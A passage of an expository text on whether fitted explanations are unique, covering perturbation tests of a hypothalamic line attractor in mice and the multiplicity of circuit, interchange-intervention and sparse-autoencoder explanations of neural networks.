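The best-known use of interventions to test a fitted latent state began with a study of aggression in mice. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) analysed recordings from the ventromedial hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. Stimulating certain neurons there makes a male mouse attack, yet few of them are active specifically during attacks. For each of six males, the researchers fitted a model that has seven or eight latent variables and switches between several linear transition rules.

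One latent variable had a time constant above 50 seconds, far longer than the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, this variable averaged 0.30 while the mouse sniffed an intruder, 0.66 during dominance mounting and 0.82 during attacks. Across 14 animals, the time constant explained 77% of the variation in time spent attacking. Nair and colleagues interpreted the variable as the intensity of an aggressive state, stored as a position on a line attractor. The attractor is leaky, since activity slowly declines along it.

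The same method found no line attractor in the medial preoptic area, a neighbouring region involved in mating, so it doesn't produce one in every recording. But that comparison can't rule out a feedforward chain, which also scores highly in such fits. Nair and colleagues wrote that a definitive test would require perturbing the neurons, and predicted that activity pushed off the line would soon return to it.

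The time constants also predict whether repeated pulses along the line will accumulate. If activity fades with a time constant of 100 seconds, 82% of it remains after 20 seconds. Pulses of size 1 given every 20 seconds should leave 0.82 just before the second pulse, 1.49 before the third and 2.04 before the fourth. With a time constant of 5 seconds, less than 2% of each pulse would remain by the next one, so almost nothing would accumulate.

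Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested both predictions. Stimulating single cells requires holding the mouse's head still, so the mouse can't fight. But many of these neurons are also active when a mouse watches other mice fight. In freely moving animals, about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the slow latent variable were the same in fighting and watching.

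The researchers recorded a mouse's neural activity while it watched other mice fight, fitted a model with one slow and one fast latent variable, and removed the other mice. They then used light to stimulate five neurons that contributed strongly to one of the two variables, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart.

| Stimulated neurons | Mice | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five "slow" neurons | 8 | Pulses add up and activity persists | Activity rose with each pulse and stayed above baseline, levelling off after the third |
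| Five "fast" neurons | 7 | Activity soon returns to the line | Activity returned to baseline between pulses |
| "Fast" neurons after "slow" ones | Not stated in the main text | Activity returns to its new position on the line | It returned to the raised level |
| Randomly chosen neurons | Not stated in the main text | No movement along either axis | None |

The intervals after pulses to slow neurons differed significantly from one another ($p$ from 0.001 to 0.04). The fast neurons showed no sign of accumulation ($p > 0.99$). The levelling-off suggests that the line has an end.

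Vinograd and colleagues chose the neurons by their weights in the columns of the readout matrix. Those weights depend on the latent axes, which came initially from factor analysis, so an equivalent model with rotated axes might have selected different neurons. The result still holds, because one group of real neurons produced lasting activity and another did not, whatever axes the model uses.

Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, studied related neurons in females. In 15 mice, the slowest latent variable during mating had an average time constant of 111 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for the next slowest. In three behaving females, the researchers used light to inhibit the region for ten seconds at a time. Activity moved off the line and then returned to a nearby point on it. The model predicted this return even though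 it was fitted without data from the inhibition periods or the 20 seconds after each one. The main text does not quantify how precisely activity returned, and three mice is a small sample.

They also found evidence that the method alone doesn't produce the line attractor. They followed the same neurons in four females over several days. The line attractor score averaged 1.9 on days when a female was receptive to mating and 0.05 on other days. The line attractor also disappeared after the ovaries were removed and came back with hormone treatment.

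### Which alternatives remain

A system that only follows its inputs could produce slow activity without storing anything. The inhibition experiment doesn't rule this out, because a steady input would push activity back to the same level as soon as the inhibition ended. Liu and colleagues also interrupted the males' mating for one to five minutes, and activity in the females stayed high, so it doesn't need continuous contact. But the male was still in the cage. The stimulation by Vinograd and colleagues is stronger evidence, since the activity persisted after the other mice had gone and the light was off. The stimulated neurons might still excite another brain region that sends the activity back, and recording from one region can't rule this out.

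The memory might also lie within individual cells that stay active by themselves once excited. To test this, the researchers stimulated 25 slow neurons one at a time. Other slow neurons became active and stayed active, even when the analysis excluded those within 50 micrometres of the stimulated cell, which stray light might have reached. The activity therefore spreads through the network, but it could still persist partly because each cell that receives the signal stays active by itself.

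Slow-acting chemical signals could also account for much of the memory's persistence. In the network models of Vinograd and colleagues, the slowest time constant is $\tau/|1-\lambda|$, as in the simulated integrators, but $\tau$ is now the time constant of a synapse. With fast synapses of 0.1 seconds, a memory of 100 seconds requires $\lambda = 0.999$, and a drop to 0.989 would shorten it to 9 seconds. With synapses that act for 20 seconds, $\lambda = 0.8$ is enough, and the same drop shortens the memory only to 95 seconds. At the measured density of connections, models with fast synapses did not reproduce the recorded time constants, while models with slow synapses did once they included inhibition. Vinograd and colleagues also report that the line attractor depends on receptors for oxytocin or vasopressin, two slow-acting signalling molecules.

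Slow signalling is compatible with a line attractor, but it makes recurrent connections less necessary. The simulations covered synaptic time constants of up to 20 seconds. By the same formula, a signal that lasted 100 seconds would need no recurrent excitation.

Vinograd and colleagues cite a correlation as evidence for recurrent connections. In eight mice, the strength of the connections between slow neurons explained 87% of the variation in the decay time of the line attractor. They measured this strength by the total activity of non-stimulated neurons after the third pulse, but that total also depends on the decay time. If every pulse had the same immediate effect in two mice with time constants of 50 and 200 seconds, the total over the 20 seconds after the third pulse would be 48% higher in the second mouse, compared with 15% higher after the first pulse. The measured correlation was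 also weaker after the first pulse, explaining 59% of the variation. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the way they measured connection strength.

The feedforward chain is the hardest alternative to exclude. Pulses to its early stages would also add up and last, while pulses to unrelated neurons would fade. With fast synapses, a chain would need about 1,000 stages to hold a signal for 100 seconds, which seems implausible for a small region. If signalling at each stage lasted 20 seconds, five stages would be enough, so the evidence for slow signalling makes a chain more plausible.

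The measured connections don't show whether the slow neurons form loops either. About 36% of the tested pairs of slow neurons showed an influence stronger than any that a slow neuron had on a fast one. A network without loops could also produce this figure, because up to half of all ordered pairs can show an influence even when each neuron influences only later ones. Showing that there are loops would require evidence that influence runs in both directions.

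A better test would follow individual neurons as the activity fades. In a line attractor, the whole pattern shrinks together, whereas in a chain, activity passes from one group of neurons to the next. Stimulating a late neuron in a chain should also have a much shorter effect than stimulating an early one. Averaging over all the slow neurons hides both differences.

The pulses in these experiments also can't have been hard interventions on the slow latent variable. A hard intervention would have reset it to the same value each time, so the pulses would not have added up. The accumulation that supports the line attractor is therefore evidence that the stimulation does not meet the identifiability theorem's assumption. That assumption is needed to fix the latent axes in this way, though not to test the dynamics. Silencing neurons might come closer to meeting it, but a latent variable usually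 depends on many neurons, and overriding a few of them does not override the variable. Nejatbakhsh and Wang list models of interventions on neurons, rather than on latent variables, as future work.

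## Whether explanations of a trained network are unique

Researchers can intervene on a trained neural network far more freely than on a brain. They can change any activation (the value of a unit for a given input) and repeat a run exactly. The weights and code specify every step, so in one sense they give the complete mechanism, but a list of millions of multiplications explains little to a human reader. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* therefore look for a much shorter account that gives a simple algorithm and the places in the network where its steps happen. Even with full access, several such accounts can fit the same network.

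### All the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for an exhaustive search. They trained the networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are 0 or 1. Their main example is XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of its inputs $A$ and $B$ is 1. The XOR network had two hidden layers of three units each.

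Many researchers start by looking for a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives the same answers when it runs alone, and then work out what its units compute. *Circuit error* is the share of inputs on which the circuit $S$ and the full network $N$ disagree:

$$\text{circuit error} = 1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\big[S(x_i)=N(x_i)\big] .$$

Méloux and colleagues tested each possible circuit in the XOR network with all other units and connections removed, and 85 made no errors. They then looked for ways to label each unit in these circuits with a logic gate that matched its activity. They found an average of about 536 consistent sets of labels per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

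The same activity in a single unit can fit more than one logical label. Suppose a unit's activity is $A+B$, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes "$A$ or $B$" if we count everything above 0.5 as "on", and "$A$ and $B$" if we count only values above 1.5. In one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 consistent sets of labels for one circuit. In 12 of them, one unit computes "not both" and its neighbour computes "neither", while in the other 12 these roles are swapped.

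Redundancy can also make explanations non-unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, in which a network copies its input $X$ into two units, $A$ and $B$, and outputs "$A$ or $B$". Either unit alone forms a circuit that makes no errors, and preferring the smallest circuit doesn't choose between the two, because they are equally small. Intervening on the units rules out both circuits. Setting either unit to 1 while $X$ is 0 changes the output to 1, and only the circuit that contains both units predicts this for both $A$ and $B$.

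### Swapping activations between runs

Other researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for its variables in the network. They test a match with an *interchange intervention*. They run the network on a "source" input and record some units, then run it on a "base" input and replace the activity of those units with the recorded values. They do the same to the matching variable in the algorithm. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of cases in which the algorithm and the network then give the same output. For a variable $V$ of algorithm $G$, matched to the units $U$ of network $N$, it is

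$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{b,s}\mathbf 1\big[G_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)=N_{U\leftarrow U(s)}(b)\big],$$

where $b$ and $s$ run over all $n$ possible inputs.

A hand-built network with the hidden units $h_1=A+B$ and $h_2=\max(0,A+B-1)$ computes XOR by outputting 1 if $h_1-2h_2$ is above 0.5. Suppose we match $h_1$ to $P$, meaning "$A$ or $B$", and $h_2$ to $Q$, meaning "$A$ and $B$". The algorithms "$P$ and not $Q$" and "exactly one of $P$ and $Q$" then both give the right answer for every input. They differ only if $P=0$ and $Q=1$, which no input can produce.

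An interchange intervention can produce the case where $P$ is false and $Q$ is true. When the value of $h_2$ from the source input $(1,1)$ is inserted into the run on the base input $(0,0)$, the network calculates $0-2=-2$ and outputs 0. "$P$ and not $Q$" predicts this output, whereas "exactly one of $P$ and $Q$" predicts 1. For each variable, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1 for the first algorithm and 15/16 for the second. Interventions can therefore distinguish algorithms that give the same outputs on all ordinary inputs.

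The interventions did not single out one explanation of the trained networks. For the main XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, in 159 different alignments with the network's units. For the other XOR network, they tried 56 formulas, and the interventions excluded all but four.

### How far the tiny networks carry

XOR has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so a circuit needs just four correct answers to have zero error, and some circuits will get them by luck. One might expect this to happen less often in larger networks trained on harder tasks.

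When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit-based explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. But networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model is far larger than these networks and also does far more, so we can't clearly predict from these two trends whether it would have more or fewer explanations.

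Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. But the layers they searched had only three units each, so this is still mostly a result about a tiny network. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why it would.

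### When the map does the computing

In larger networks, a variable is usually spread over many units, so researchers first change the axes of the hidden vector and then intervene on the new coordinates. Causal abstraction, the theory behind this method, defines when a simple algorithm counts as a description of a complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a way to avoid "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's inner workings.

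The theory allows any invertible map from the hidden vector to the new coordinates. This is too permissive, because Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under some assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, with an IIA of 1. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden vectors, that every layer has some hidden vector for each possible output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

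XOR shows how a map can manufacture a fit. Suppose the first layer only copies $A$ and $B$, and later layers compute XOR. Choose a map that sends $(A,B)$ to $(A,\,A\oplus B)$, where $\oplus$ stands for XOR. It leaves the points $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in place and exchanges $(1,0)$ with $(1,1)$, which a smooth invertible map of the plane can do. The second new coordinate is now the answer. If we replace it with the answer $c$ from another run and map back, the first layer holds $(A,\,A\oplus c)$, and the later layers compute

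$$A\oplus(A\oplus c)=c .$$

The network behaves exactly as if the first layer had already computed XOR, although the map computed it and that layer only copied its input.

A rotation can't do this, because reading XOR from one linear coordinate would require a straight line that separates $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ from $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and no such line exists. The usual search method restricts the map to rotations and reflections, so the map can't add such a computation itself.

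Sutter and colleagues compared flexible maps with rotations on Pythia, a family of language models, using sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Anna handed the keys to", where the right completion is the name that appears only once. With a flexible map, a simple algorithm for this task reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training. With rotations, IIA rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

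New test data can expose some of these false fits. The flexible map generalised to new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names absent from the data used to fit it. An ordinary held-out test would therefore not have revealed the problem.

Allowing only rotations assumes that networks store variables along straight directions or in flat subspaces, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some variables are not stored that way. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, rotations recovered the intermediate results well in the early layers but much less well in the third, while flexible maps recovered them in all three. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be, but they advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe that the variables are stored linearly.

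### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

Sparse autoencoders look for meaningful directions without a candidate algorithm. They approximate a hidden vector $h$ by

$$\hat h = W z + b ,$$

where $z$ has many more entries than $h$, but almost all of them are zero for any given word. Each column of $W$ is a direction called a feature. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, such as legal citations or adverbs of frequency. Sparsity is meant to fix the axes, much as varimax does in factor analysis.

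Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of a small Pythia model. Both received the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired up the features as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if the cosine between the directions was at least 0.7. Even by this generous standard, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, only 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When they compared nine of the smaller autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Many of these features had clear meanings, so a single run misses interpretable features.

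In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These autoencoders were smaller, with 16,384 features, and the matching rule was less strict, which may partly explain the difference from the earlier figures.

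The unstable features also mattered less. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's next-word predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Unstable features were more often about spelling fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

These features rarely recurred individually, but together they covered a similar part of the space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly each time, while features in the plane had only about a 25% chance of recurring. Different runs found different axes within the plane, which is rotational ambiguity confined to one region of the hidden space. The simulation shows that this ambiguity can produce unstable features, but not that it accounts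 for all of them in GPT-2.

More training reduced the share of unstable features only to about 8%. An older type of autoencoder that penalises the sum of the activations had only 0.3% unstable features, but it reconstructed 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the main type at similar sparsity. As with varimax, this stability may reflect only the method's preference for certain axes.

### Comparisons with untrained networks

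A method that finds meaning in a network with random weights can't be trusted when it finds meaning in a trained one. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders trained on untrained transformers still produce features with plausible automatic descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same in an untrained GPT-2, but almost no features were stable across runs. The failure was therefore visible when they compared runs, but not from the descriptions alone.

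*The Dead Salmons* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper proposes routinely checking AI models by using many randomised copies of the network as surrogate data. These copies are much easier to make than good surrogates for brain recordings.

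The paper tries this on *probes*, simple classifiers or regressions that predict some property from hidden vectors, with 100 randomised networks in each case:

| Property and model | Compared with guessing or a simple baseline | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer does better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Large effects | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
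| Latitude and longitude of named places (Pythia) | Large effects, even before the first layer | The final layers are clearly better |

A random network still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews, which helps explain the result for film reviews. For the place names, the word vectors alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Comparing a probe with guessing therefore doesn't show what a network computes, since much of the information is already in the network's input.

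Passing this test only shows that training made a difference. Like other tests with surrogates, it doesn't identify the right explanation.

### Different analysts, different circuits

Researchers can reasonably analyse one network on one task in different ways. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much this matters, because EU law requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems and circuits are an obvious candidate for it. The study used GPT-2 small and the same name-completion task. Mahale listed seven kinds of choice, such as how to switch off a connection and how to score a circuit, drew each option from published software, and fixed the plan in advance. Of the resulting 15,840 analyses, 7,561 found a circuit that met the selection rule. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about its size and the layers it mainly uses.

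In 73.2% of pairs, the two analyses led to different claims. The most common claim accounted for 41.1% of the analyses, far below the 80% that Mahale set as the most lenient standard. About 48% of the analyses located the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Using the same method to score circuits, the most influential choice, reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%.

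The headline figure probably overstates the disagreement between careful analysts. A third of the circuits had just ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and few people would accept circuits of that size as explanations, since they got only about half of the prompts right. But among circuits with 500 to 2,000 connections, 43% to 57% of same-size pairs also gave conflicting claims. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the claim, the overall disagreement was 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The circuits therefore carry some information about the model, but the choice of analysis still matters.

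Mahale tested whether the different-looking circuits do the same thing by checking whether they got the same prompts right. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement. The study covers one model and one task, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

It may be possible to tell whether two models use the same algorithm even when that algorithm is hard to determine. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They make variants of a model that use the same algorithm by altering parts that don't contribute to the behaviour. They then check whether the model's hidden vectors are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other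 model, using a similarity measure that ignores linear changes of axes.

Each of $n$ rounds makes this comparison once for each model. If $s$ is the number of times that a model's own variant is closer, the score, called congruity, is

$$1-\left|\frac sn-1\right| .$$

If the models are interchangeable, their own variants win half of the $2n$ comparisons, so $s=n$ and congruity is 1. If the variants always win, congruity is 0.

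Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different algorithms that sort the list, and 0.01 between algorithms that sort and algorithms that count. Congruity can therefore also show that two different algorithms are related.

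On the name-completion task, average similarity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between them. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families, so this pattern was expected. But the families also differ in architecture and training data, and similarity scores can reflect these differences, as they did for recurrent networks. The method also requires knowing which parts of a model are irrelevant to the task. Sun and Toneva identified these parts from published circuits, but Mahale's results suggest that such circuits may depend on who did the analysis.

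### Must an explanation be unique?

How much the lack of a unique explanation matters depends on the claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate this with a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from hidden vectors | Information about refusal is present | The model uses that information to refuse |
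| Changing the hidden vectors changes how often the model refuses | This change controls refusal on the tested prompts | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work against new attacks |
| For one harmful answer, a certain change would have led to refusal | The change would have worked for that prompt | It would work for other prompts |

A pilot study compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The study relied on the usual meaning of words such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

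Uniqueness matters to people who want to know how a network really works, because if two incompatible algorithms pass every test, nobody can justifiably say that the network uses one rather than the other. *The Dead Salmons* argues that people who believe each network has one true algorithm are the ones who most need evidence that singles it out. Until they have that evidence, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits.

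Others think an explanation need only help people predict and control a model. Paulo and Belrose take this view of sparse autoencoders. They regard the features as a useful way to divide up the hidden space rather than a list of what the model "truly" uses. The same idea appeared in a dispute over interventions on subspaces. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that these interventions can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that the resulting explanations can still be used to predict and control the model's behaviour.

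Joshi and colleagues object that passing current tests is weak evidence that an explanation will hold in new situations, unless the tests rule out explanations that would fail there. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders, which worked on familiar data but failed on data of a different kind. The objection is strong when safety depends on the explanation, but weaker when the aim is to generate ideas or when someone can check each result.

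A third view holds, correctly, that several explanations can be true at once because they describe different levels. For example, "the network computes XOR" and "the network computes *or* and *and*, then combines them" don't conflict. This doesn't remove the problem that Méloux and colleagues found, because they compared explanations at the same level and for the same purpose. They also mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Rival explanations of a network often make different predictions. If they disagree about the effect of some intervention, a researcher can test which is right by carrying it out. If they agree about every possible intervention, they differ only in description, like those of the two modellers of the symptom diary.

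In practice, it is hard to find the interventions that matter among an enormous number of possible ones, but some uses require less precision than others. Joshi and colleagues suggest that an affine ambiguity is harmless for sorting inputs into two classes, since a straight boundary stays straight under an affine map. To steer a model, it may be enough to identify the subspace that holds a concept. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual variables, as in the example of the robot, the cup and the knife.
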